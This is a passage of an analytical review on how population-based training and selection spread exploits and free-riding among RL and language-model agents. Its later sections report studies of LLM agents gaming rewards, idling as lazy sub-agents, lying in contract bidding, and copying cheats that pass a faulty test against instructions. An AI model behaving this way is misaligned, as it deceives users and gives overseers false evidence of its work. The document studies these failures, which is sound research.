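With a very long interval, training can change an agent so much that the weights it copied no longer matter. Borghi and colleagues work out what PBT selects for in that case. They assume an extremely large population and enough training between selections for each agent's weights to settle into a stable pattern of random variation. Let μ(θ|h) be the probability of ending up with weights θ after training with settings h. Selection among settings then acts on an effective fitness,

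F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ, h)) μ(θ|h) dθ

where F is the ordinary fitness. The integral averages over all the weights that training with these settings might produce. In this limit, PBT selects settings for the agents they tend to produce. An exploit that one agent happened to learn would not survive the next interval unless its settings made the exploit likely to appear again.

The exponential comes from their copying rule, which weights each agent by exp(F) and so gives a lot of influence to rare high scores. Suppose one choice of settings always gives a fitness of 2, while another gives 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%. The second choice has an average fitness of only 0.1 but an effective fitness of about 5.4, so selection favours it about 30 to 1. If the score of 10 came from an exploit, this rule would favour settings that occasionally lead to the exploit over settings that reliably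 produce honest play.

Borghi and colleagues also prove that the population's average settings approach the best ones, under the further assumptions that there is a single best choice of settings and that selection is strong enough. The proof does not cover the truncation rule that standard PBT uses, and it's hard to know whether a large network's weights settle as the theory requires. In a simple simulation, though, the distribution of settings came closer to the theory's prediction as the researchers increased the training between selections from 20 steps to 100.

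### Measuring fitness and replacing agents

A designer can change the interval without changing when or how PBT measures fitness. The documentation of Ray Tune, a software library that includes PBT, lists the interval separately from the choice to select all agents together or each when it is ready. If PBT selects agents at different times, it may compare one agent with others that have trained for longer.

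In another simulation, Borghi and colleagues trained 100 agents on a simple problem and selected among them every 50 steps. The population's typical fitness jumped after each selection and then declined until the next. Copying had given many agents good weights, but because their settings had been altered, training then moved them toward a slightly wrong target. A score taken just after copying therefore mostly reflects the weights an agent inherited, while a later score also reflects the effect of its new settings.

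In the Brax experiments, each score came from 512 episodes whatever the interval, so frequent selection did not make the scores noisier. But if an agent's score comes only from its training since the last selection, a shorter interval means the score is based on fewer episodes. Borghi and colleagues trained 500 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and found that averaging more of each agent's recent episodes made selection steadier and helped the population improve faster.

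A selection rule can also ignore small differences that may be due to luck. Sample Factory, a system for fast reinforcement learning, selects every 5 million frames and lets one agent copy another only if the gap between their win rates is large. Suppose two equally good agents each have a 50% chance of winning any game, and PBT scores each on 100 games. The difference between their measured win rates will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If copying required a 20-point gap, a given one of them would lead by that much in only about one comparison in 400. The same rule would slow the spread of any agent with a real but modest advantage, whether from skill or from an exploit.

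The fraction of agents replaced at each selection also affects how long agents survive. Doulazmi and colleagues say they could have varied this fraction instead of the interval, but they kept it at 25% to isolate the effect of timing. If one of 32 agents is replaced every million steps, the top agent's descendants take over in 31 million steps. If eight are replaced every 5 million steps, takeover takes almost the same time, 30 million steps. But a new copy trains for 1 million steps before its first test under the first schedule and 5 million under the second, so the two schedules can favour different agents.

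### Which cheats would benefit

None of these studies counted exploits, so any conclusion they suggest about cheating is an inference. To illustrate the main possibilities, suppose three agents train in the parcel depot. An honest agent starts at 10 points and gains 2 per million steps. A second agent shuttles one parcel through the door and immediately scores 40, but never improves. A third slowly learns to make the door sensor count each parcel many times, scoring 5 for the first 30 million steps and 200 after that.

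| Agent | Score after 1 million steps | After 20 million | After 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12 | 50 | 110 |
| Parcel-shuttling | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sensor-tampering | 5 | 5 | 200 |

If the first selection comes after 1 million steps, the parcel-shuttler wins. After 20 million steps the honest agent wins, and after 50 million the tampering agent does. A longer interval helps against quick exploits that honest play eventually beats, but it can give slower exploits time to overtake honest play. No interval will stop an exploit that outscores honest play from the start and stays ahead. Lengthening the interval from 1 million to 50 million steps would only delay a six-round takeover from 6 million steps to 300 million.

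The same reasoning applies to the multiple-interval method. Its slow groups could preserve honest agents until they outscore the parcel-shuttler, and those agents could then replace shuttlers in the fast groups. But if shuttling scored more than honest play throughout, the exploit would spread to the slow groups, because the method stops settings but not weights from passing from fast groups to slow ones, and a learned exploit lies mostly in the weights. The slow groups would also give an exploit like sensor-tampering more time to succeed than ordinary fast PBT would.

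Training between selections also affects whether an exploit spreads. Agents can keep an exploit throughout the interval if the training reward favours it, but they may lose it before PBT copies them if training works against it. For selection to spread an exploit that training works against, the interval generally has to be long enough for the exploit to bring a benefit and short enough that agents don't unlearn it. Cooperation in the test by Krueger and colleagues fits this pattern, since its benefit came after a single step and training gradually removed it.

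Selection can also favor agents that were only lucky. Suppose 32 equally good agents receive scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top eight will average about 12 points above their true level, but their copies will be no better than the agents they replace. PBT gains nothing from copying them and loses some diversity. More frequent selection repeats this mistake more often, and replacing a larger fraction of the population loses more diversity each time.

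Luck during exploration is different because copies of a lucky agent inherit what it learned along with its weights. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude from their fixed-settings test that a significant share of PBT's gains comes from this kind of luck. A reward exploit that one agent finds by chance could spread in the same way, even if PBT never tunes a setting.

The copying rule strongly affects whether an exploit that works only some of the time will spread. Suppose an exploit earns 200 points in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others, while honest agents always earn 50. If PBT ranks agents on a single episode, an agent with the exploit has a 10% chance of ranking at the top and a 90% chance of ranking at the bottom. While the exploit is rare, truncation selection overwrites far more of its carriers than it copies, so the exploit tends to die out. The exp(F) rule could favour the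 exploit, because it would make a very large number of copies of the occasional high scorers and does not single out low scorers for replacement. Averaging over hundreds of episodes would give the exploit a score of about 20, so honest agents would beat it under either rule.

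## Free-riding in teams of evolved and trained agents

Agents that train in separate copies of an environment cannot free-ride on one another's work. When agents work in teams, the designer must also choose which agents to put together and whether to copy agents based on their own scores or their team's.

Both choices matter in the parcel depot. Suppose half the agents clear jams, and selection copies agents in proportion to either their own score or their team's total. The table shows how the share of agents that clear jams changes after one round, in percentage points.

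| Teams | Copying by own score | Copying by team total |
|---|---|---|
| Formed at random | −3.3 | +3.3 |
| Five copies of one agent | +16.7 | +16.7 |

In random teams, a clearer delivers 14 parcels on average and a free-rider 16, so individual selection favours free-riders. But a clearer's team delivers 80 on average and a free-rider's team 70, so team selection favours clearers. In teams made up of copies of one agent, every clearer delivers 20 and every free-rider 10, so both individual and team selection favour clearers.

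### Identical and mixed teams of robots

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested all four combinations on simulated robots. Ten small wheeled robots had three minutes to move tokens to one side of a 50-centimetre square arena. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two. A simple neural network steered each robot. The robot's genome fixed the network's weights, so the robots evolved but did not learn.

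Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, with 20 runs per combination. The robots in an identical team all had the same genome. Those in a mixed team had ten different genomes and were no more alike than robots from different teams. The chance of being a parent was proportional to the score of the individual or the team.

| Task | Tokens | Points | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
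| Individual | 6 small | 1 to the robot that moves the token | Mixed teams, individual selection |
| Cooperative | 4 large | 1 to every team member | Identical teams, either kind of selection |
| Altruistic | 6 small, 4 large | As above for each size | Identical teams, either kind of selection |

Mixed teams won the individual task because they tried out ten times as many genomes. When Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and the same number of tests per genome, the difference disappeared.

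In the cooperative task, the best scores of identical teams were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. Mixed teams did worse partly because every member got the same points, so selection could not favour the carriers over the rest. The researchers then gave five points to each of the two carriers instead, and again equalised the number of genomes. Individual selection now worked better than team selection in mixed teams, but identical teams still did best, probably because a robot in a mixed team had to coordinate with nine different partners, and these partners changed every generation.

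Free-riding appeared in the altruistic task. Mixed teams had similar total scores under team and individual selection, but they collected a larger proportion of the large tokens under team selection and a larger proportion of the small ones under individual selection.

The best evidence comes from a change of scoring partway through a run. Mixed teams first evolved for 300 generations under individual selection, with each carrier of a large token receiving five points, and they came to favour large tokens. The researchers then gave every team member one point for each large token instead. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, so only the distribution of points changed. By generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens, and team scores had fallen significantly. A robot that moved small tokens kept those points to itself and also got a point for every large token its teammates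 moved. Some robots still moved large tokens at the end, which Waibel and colleagues attributed to networks too simple to tell the two sizes apart reliably.

Team selection prevented this change of strategy, but it was inefficient at finding good robots because it copies weak robots that have strong teammates and discards strong robots that have weak ones. If the scores of a team's ten robots vary independently, proportional copying of whole teams improves the average robot only a tenth as fast as proportional copying of individuals. Under truncation selection, copying whole teams is about a third as fast.

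Teams of identical robots avoid both problems, since no robot can inherit a tendency to exploit its own teammates. But they reduce genetic diversity: a population of 100 such teams contains at most 100 different genomes instead of 1,000, which makes it easier for evolution to get stuck on a mediocre solution. Waibel and colleagues suggest using more teams. They did not test teams of partly related robots, or tasks that reward specialists, where mixed teams may do better.

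Identical teams would also be harder to maintain in PBT, because copies that learn separately can diverge before the next selection. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the team's members share one set of weights throughout training.

### Evolving a reward for cooperation

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* combines selection with learning. Its agents play two grid games in groups of five, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

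In the game Cleanup, players get a point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level of waste, none grow. Someone has to leave the orchard to clean the water, which earns no points. A player that stays in the orchard while others clean is a free-rider.

In Harvest, new apples grow only near existing ones, and they grow faster where there are more of them. A player that strips a patch bare gets more apples now but leaves everyone with fewer later. Players contribute to the group by holding back, and a free-rider takes apples while others hold back. In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

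The agents change on two timescales. In the fast loop, reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, the network that chooses its actions, to maximise

rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + uᵢ

where rᵢᴱ is what player i earns in the game and uᵢ comes from a second, very small network, the reward network. Its inputs are the recent earnings of all five players. If this network gives a positive value to other players' apples, the agent can learn to clean even though cleaning earns it no points.

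In the slow loop, PBT copies policy weights and evolves the reward network along with settings such as the learning rate. Fitness is a running average of only the points earned in the game, with each new episode weighted at 0.1%. Agents trained for 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes, before they were eligible for selection.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing players. Random matchmaking drew them from the population of 50 regardless of behaviour. Assortative matchmaking ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks.

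| Matchmaking | Reward network | Group's points in Cleanup | Group's points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Assortative | None | No improvement | No improvement |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group | As good as assortative | As good as assortative |

The 400 points in Harvest are what a group gets if everyone collects apples as fast as possible.

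Reward networks did little under random matchmaking because selection made them selfish. An agent that cleans gives up apples, and relatedness in random groups is about zero, so PBT copies the agents that leave the cleaning to others. This continues even when the whole group scores nothing, because doing slightly better than the others is enough for an agent to be copied.

Assortative matchmaking groups cleaners together, so the benefit of cleaning goes to other cleaners. But it made no difference without a reward network, probably because cleaning gave agents no reward, so reinforcement learning taught them to stop and left hardly any cooperators to group together. Reward networks change only through selection, so they could preserve a tendency to cooperate while the policy was learning.

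The shared version solves the problem by changing the level of selection. Reward networks form their own population. In each episode, five different policies receive the same reward network. PBT scores that network on the group's total points, but still scores each policy on its own points. Selection among policies may therefore have continued to favour free-riders, but the results suggest that training on the shared reward outweighed this effect.

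In Cleanup, earnings tended to be less equal than in Harvest even when the group did well, since an efficient group may have some members clean while others pick apples. An agent that never cleans could therefore be a free-rider or a specialist in picking, and the group's total score isn't enough to tell which.

Assortative matchmaking needs a way to measure cooperation. In Cleanup, the researchers counted the steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, they treated an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than the group's average, but an agent could also earn less because it was incompetent or had been fined a lot.

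An agent could also try to game the measure by cleaning in one episode and free-riding in the next. In the depot, it would deliver 22 parcels when free-riding among clearers, then 8 as the only clearer in a team of free-riders. Its average of 15 would be lower than the 20 delivered by a steady clearer among clearers. But an agent that faked the signal, appearing to clear jams without losing any time, could deliver 22 in every round, and selection would copy it. The researchers acknowledge that assortative matchmaking is limited by its need for honest signals, which are not normally available. Their shared networks don't need such signals, but they assume that every agent can see the others' exact rewards.

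### Passengers in Capture the Flag

Many team games don't directly record who contributed. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games* (2018), when they trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to bring back each other's flag, and PBT selected agents for winning, which means having more captures than the other team after five minutes.

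For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others of similar skill. A candidate with an even chance of beating the first agent was about seven times as likely to be picked as one with an 83% chance. The system then assigned the four to teams at random. This process assorts agents by skill, which doesn't ensure that contributors play with contributors.

The agents' ratings came from Elo, the system used in chess, with a team's rating taken as the sum of its members' ratings. If D is one team's total minus the other's, the first team's chance of winning is

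P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

PBT used this formula to estimate how often a team of two copies of one agent would beat a team of two copies of another. The weaker agent could then copy the stronger one.

Random teams make this method fairly good at finding passengers. If a passenger's rating is 200 points below everyone else's, its team should win only 24% of games, and a team of two such passengers only 9%. One lucky game with a strong partner has little effect on the passenger's rating, because it will soon have a different partner.

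If two agents always play together, however, their results reveal only the sum of their ratings. A pair rated 1,200 and 800 has the same predicted win rate as a pair rated 1,000 each, so no number of games can distinguish them. The same difficulty affects the paper's tournament with human players. Humans beat a pair of trained agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and then with a 5% chance of winning. That win rate alone can't show how much the human contributed. A separate test avoided this problem by teaming up two professional games testers, who won 25% of their games against a pair of agents after hours of practice.

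Adding ratings also assumes that a player contributes the same amount with any partner. Suppose a passenger plays beside agents good enough to win 45% of games almost alone. The formula predicts that two such passengers would win 40% of games against two ordinary agents, but they might never capture a flag. Training games would not have exposed the error, because the system never put two copies of the same agent in one game.

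A separate test, in a version of the game without opponents, did use teams of copies. Pairs of the final agent averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the game's scripted players. This is good evidence that the final agent did not depend on a stronger partner, though it does not rule out free-riders elsewhere in the population.

Training rewards can also encourage passengers. The game's default scoring gives a player 6 points for capturing a flag and 5 points when a teammate does, so a passenger would get most of the reward for someone else's capture. Jaderberg and colleagues instead let each agent's rewards for 13 events evolve, and selected agents by their estimated chance of winning. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The paper doesn't say whether these followers were protecting the teammate or following without helping.

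### Agents that learn to free-ride

Free-riding can spread without selection. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents on Cleanup with reinforcement learning and no copying between them. They divided the agents into teams of equal size and gave each agent the average reward of its team, so an agent in a team of one received only its own reward.

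When each of six agents was its own team, they hardly cleaned the river, and few apples grew. In one typical run, a single agent did the cleaning while the other five benefited from its work. Since no agent could copy another, each free-rider must have learned the behavior on its own. Agents could learn to free-ride in the same way inside a team between two rounds of PBT.

Sharing rewards largely solved this problem, but sharing them among all six agents was not best. When all six formed one team, four usually cleaned and two picked apples. With two teams of three or three teams of two, usually two cleaned and four picked, and the population earned more, possibly because an agent's own apple is worth only a sixth of a point to it in the team of six, compared with a third or a half in the smaller teams. The more widely a reward is shared, the less it indicates about each agent's own actions.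 The same loss of information made team selection inefficient for the robots.

The three-team arrangement still had free-riding, because with only two cleaners among three pairs, at least one pair has to leave the cleaning to the others. In the run that Radke and colleagues show, one pair did so, and incomes were less equal than with two teams of three. Even with this free-riding between teams, the population's total was higher than under full common interest.

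Learning agents can also cooperate more than their incentives suggest. In another experiment, 30 agents in five teams of six played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperated gave up 1 and gave the other player a benefit b. Teammates shared their rewards. Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent who doesn't know whether it faces a teammate should cooperate only if the chance that it does is at least 2/(b + 1). The chance was one in five, so such an agent should defect with b = 2 or b = 5. The agents in the experiment could see the other player's team. With b = 2 they cooperated only with teammates, but with b = 5 they learned to cooperate with everyone. The researchers compare this to reciprocity between human groups, but they do not test what caused the cooperation.

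### Language models that stop contributing

Language models trained together can show a similar failure. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They share model weights but receive different instructions, and both learn from one reward for the final answer.

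After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated the other agent's message. To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers prevented the model from attending to one message and recorded how much its next output changed. Both agents' messages had a substantial effect before training, but the reasoning agent's had much less afterward.

Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems out of 500. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence. Because the fall in accuracy was so small, the measurements of influence are much better evidence of the problem.

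Zhang and colleagues trace part of the cause to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/4 in a four-turn one. If both conversations reach the right answer, training reinforces the choices in the shorter one more strongly. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so they could benefit. When the answer is wrong, the larger weight gives shorter conversations a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues claim that the penalty is smaller and that short conversations therefore have an advantage here too, but their own inequality implies the opposite. The bias should therefore reinforce laziness mainly where lazy conversations often succeed.

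Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also added a reward for influence, estimated by averaging over similar messages from different attempts. The idea comes from the Shapley value, which credits a member of a group with its average contribution across all the groups it could join. They then trained the reasoning agent to discard earlier work and start again when necessary. The full method scored 78.4%.

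A misleading message can change the next output as much as a helpful one, so an agent rewarded only for influence could learn to disrupt its partner. The method also keeps the reward for the correct answer, which discourages this.

Unlike the free-riders in the depot, the lazy reasoning agent shares its weights with the agent that does the work, and no selection step copies one in preference to the other. Its laziness comes from shared credit and a flaw in the training formula. Selection could matter again in populations of language-model agents that copy successful members.

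*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five failures that recur in such systems. In another, an orchestrator, which assigns work to sub-agents, gets a bonus for running tasks in parallel and may start sub-agents that do nothing useful. The training method for Kimi, a family of language models, rewards both performance and parallel work, and adds a term to counter this failure. The idle sub-agents result from the orchestrator gaming its reward, so making each of them work harder would not fix the incentive the bonus creates.

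## Populations of language-model agents under selection and imitation

Selection can act on language-model agents without changing any model's weights. A successful agent may pass on its prompt, its written strategy or its choice of model. Agents that can see one another's work can also imitate a behaviour directly, and an outside observer may not be able to distinguish this from selection.

### A donor game without a control

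Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind using a donor game, in which one player can give up resources so that another gains. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), the game ran for ten generations, the top half of the agents survived each one, and new agents got advice from the survivors before writing their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Google's Gemini 1.5.

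The rise in generosity could occur without any help from the survival rule, because a language model writes each new strategy and may tend to make it more generous than the strategies described in its prompt. Suppose half the agents in a population start out generous, and in each generation a randomly chosen half of the population survives and new agents replace the rest. If a new agent turns a selfish parent's strategy into a generous one 20% of the time, and does the reverse 5% of the time, the generous share will rise from 50% to about 72% in ten generations.

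Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out this kind of bias. The differences between models don't rule it out either, since each model could write in its own way.

### A market whose rules the agents never learn

Pilgrim and colleagues added the missing control. They simulated a market of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered one arithmetic question, typically the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

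Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500. In the token market, wrong answers brought no fine, but each token of output cost one unit. Agents that went bankrupt left the market, and the same language model replaced each one by rewriting the prompt of one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round.

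The agents had no memory and received no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about how the market paid agents, and that model was instructed only to produce a variation. None of them could therefore plan to exploit the payment rule.

The neutral condition had no payments. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and each was replaced by a new agent with a rewritten version of a randomly chosen agent's prompt. Any steady trend would have to come from the rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

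| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Largest lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The neutral runs drifted towards longer and more accurate answers. With only ten runs the drift was not statistically significant, but ignoring it could have overstated the effect of selection. The accuracy market gained 57 percentage points in total, but 27 points relative to the neutral runs. Token use in the accuracy market did not rise significantly more than in the neutral runs, so the rewriting could account for the increase.

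The evidence that selection caused the change is much stronger in the token market, where accuracy and answer length both moved against the drift. Final accuracy was 57 points lower than in the neutral runs. Answers were less than half as long, and late prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore removed the working and lowered accuracy, even though the market never rewarded mistakes.

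If the market's designer wanted correct answers, these agents are reward-gaming variants. Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call this reward hacking because no agent was pursuing a reward. But a variant can raise its score while doing worse at the task without knowing that a score exists, just as the organisms in Avida passed their replication test without understanding it.

The family trees support this reading. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. That happened in none of the neutral runs, which replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate. Takeover was less complete in the accuracy market, where bankruptcies were rarer. Luck may have contributed too, since an agent that has answered one question correctly has the same profit per round as one that has answered 20 correctly.

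Selection in the token market was also unfinished, because agents still used 160 tokens on average and had to use fewer than 100 to avoid losing money. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting instruction in a pilot. The agents competed only for places in the population, so none could free-ride on another's work.

### Users who copy better-paid users

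Free-riding is possible when agents share a resource. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants play group games on their behalf. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. Willis and colleagues had each model write 512 strategies for each attitude and game, then turn them into code. The assistants played three games of 20 rounds:

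- In the public goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and shares it equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1.
- In the common pool game, each assistant takes a little or a lot from a shared stock that regrows. If everyone takes a lot in the first round, nothing is left to regrow.

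An assistant could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

After at least four games, each user compared payoffs with one other user picked at random. User i adopted user j's model and attitude with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and β, set to 1, controls the strength of selection. Two users with equal payoffs copied each other half the time, while a user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest 73% of the time. This is a mild preference, but it operated for 2,000 generations. A user who switched then received a random strategy of the new type, because people can often say which model they use but not exactly what it does. The type was heritable and a lucky strategy was not, as if PBT copied settings without weights.

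The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | Group size | Most common types | All Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini Selfish 27%, Claude Selfish 24% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT Selfish 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT Selfish 38%, Claude Selfish 31% | 18% | 57% |
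| Collective risk | 64 | GPT Selfish 80% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini Collective 43%, Gemini Selfish 41% | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | Claude Selfish 38%, GPT Selfish 29% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over most of the population when groups were large, and welfare collapsed. Willis and colleagues think Collective users did better in groups of four because some small groups contain only Collective users by chance, and those groups earn more. The same kind of variation between groups helped cooperative microbes.

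However, group size also changes the payoff from contributing. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit it gives in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. It therefore loses nearly twice as much per unit in the larger group, even before any selection between groups.

The 40% share of Collective users in small public goods groups is also weak evidence that selection favoured them, because random switching alone would keep each attitude at about 50%. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the Collective share fell to 18%, and when they made it a quarter as strong, the share rose to 53%. Collective users seem to have survived at β = 1 largely because selection against them was mild.

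The number of Selfish prompts is also a poor measure of free-riding. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection left only 12% of users with a Collective attitude, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Selfish users of Gemini made up 87% of the population, and Gemini's "selfish" strategies do well together in small groups because they often limit how much they take.

### The same model in a two-player game

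GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies did best in two of the three large-group games, but its aggressive strategies did very badly in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested the model on this game alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles.

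A population of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and removes another at random. A run ends when one attitude takes over the whole population. Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its starting share, which serves as a neutral baseline.

When the three attitudes were equally common at the start, each would take over in 33% of runs by chance alone. With the plainest prompts, aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs for GPT, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral agents did in the other two.

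Retaliation can explain why GPT's selfish strategies failed here but succeeded in large groups. GPT's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, so its cooperative strategies soon stopped cooperating with them. An aggressive agent earned about 1.1 points per round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative agents earned 3 each. In an anonymous group of 64, an agent can't punish one defector without also hurting everyone else.

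In the study's most alarming result, aggressive agents took over in 77% of runs for one Gemini 2.5 Flash prompt style. Those runs started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, so they would take over in 67% of runs by chance alone. The runs also included noise that flipped each move with a probability of 10%, which made cooperative agents retaliate by mistake. Under these conditions, three of the twelve combinations in Zúñiga Bolívar's table exceeded 67% (two according to the text), one of them by a margin small enough to be chance.

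When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its strategies before play, aggressive agents took over in 23% of the balanced runs without noise, compared with 2% without this revision. All these results depend on a single set of strategies for each model and prompt style. Each provider's own model also turned its strategies into code, so differences in coding ability may explain some of the differences between providers.

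### An agent that rewrites itself

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, use evolutionary terms for a different process. In their simulation, two agents bid for a contract. Each knows its own abilities and limits, and a client, played by GPT-4o, picks a winner based on what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o can see this private information and counts the false claims.

The tested agent then reads the record of the session, including its opponent's statements, works out what went wrong and rewrites its instructions. It does this once, without variants competing for survival or agents copying one another.

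The table shows results for six models that had neither permission to deceive nor instructions against it.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Sessions with a false claim, before | Sessions with a false claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
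| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |

Win rates rose a great deal, but the agents had made false claims in most sessions from the start. The share of turns containing deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. More frequent lying may have helped, but so could learning from opponents' bids. The "before" figures match those from a test in which agents bid without seeing the opponent.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, so deception wasn't necessary for success. But deceptive strategies transferred better to new kinds of contract. Qwen won all of the new contracts with a strategy it had revised towards deception and 67% with one revised towards honesty.

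Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but their experiment doesn't test this. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers that behave differently can't spread through a population that uses it. A test would need a mostly deceptive population, a few honest agents and some way for success to determine which agents get copied.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, come closer to such a test, though they only calculated the effects of selection. They told Kimi K2 agents to maximise their payoff either by any means, without deception or exploitation, or with deception where it helped. The agents wrote programs that could read their opponents' code. The researchers measured how each type did against the others and used those payoffs in the replicator equation to calculate how the population would change.

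In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix determined which type took over. In a grid-based coin-collecting game, agents with no rule about deception took over from every starting mix. The deceptive type therefore had no general advantage. The calculation assumes that each pairing's average payoff stays the same as the population changes, which might not hold for real agents that keep adapting.

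### Cheating by example

Cheating can spread among agents even when none are replaced. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

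Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's latest code. Automatic labels marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated.

A sentence in the team instructions caused that increase, not teamwork itself. It said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid then removed it from the team instructions, and 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

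Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, so exposure was not random, and Vaid planted records with a chosen number of accepted cheats to address this.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

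Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and reports that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat can show an agent how to pass or suggest that cheating is allowed. Both seem to increase cheating. The sentence about acceptance raised the rate without showing any method, and a working cheat with no label or name attached raised it among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

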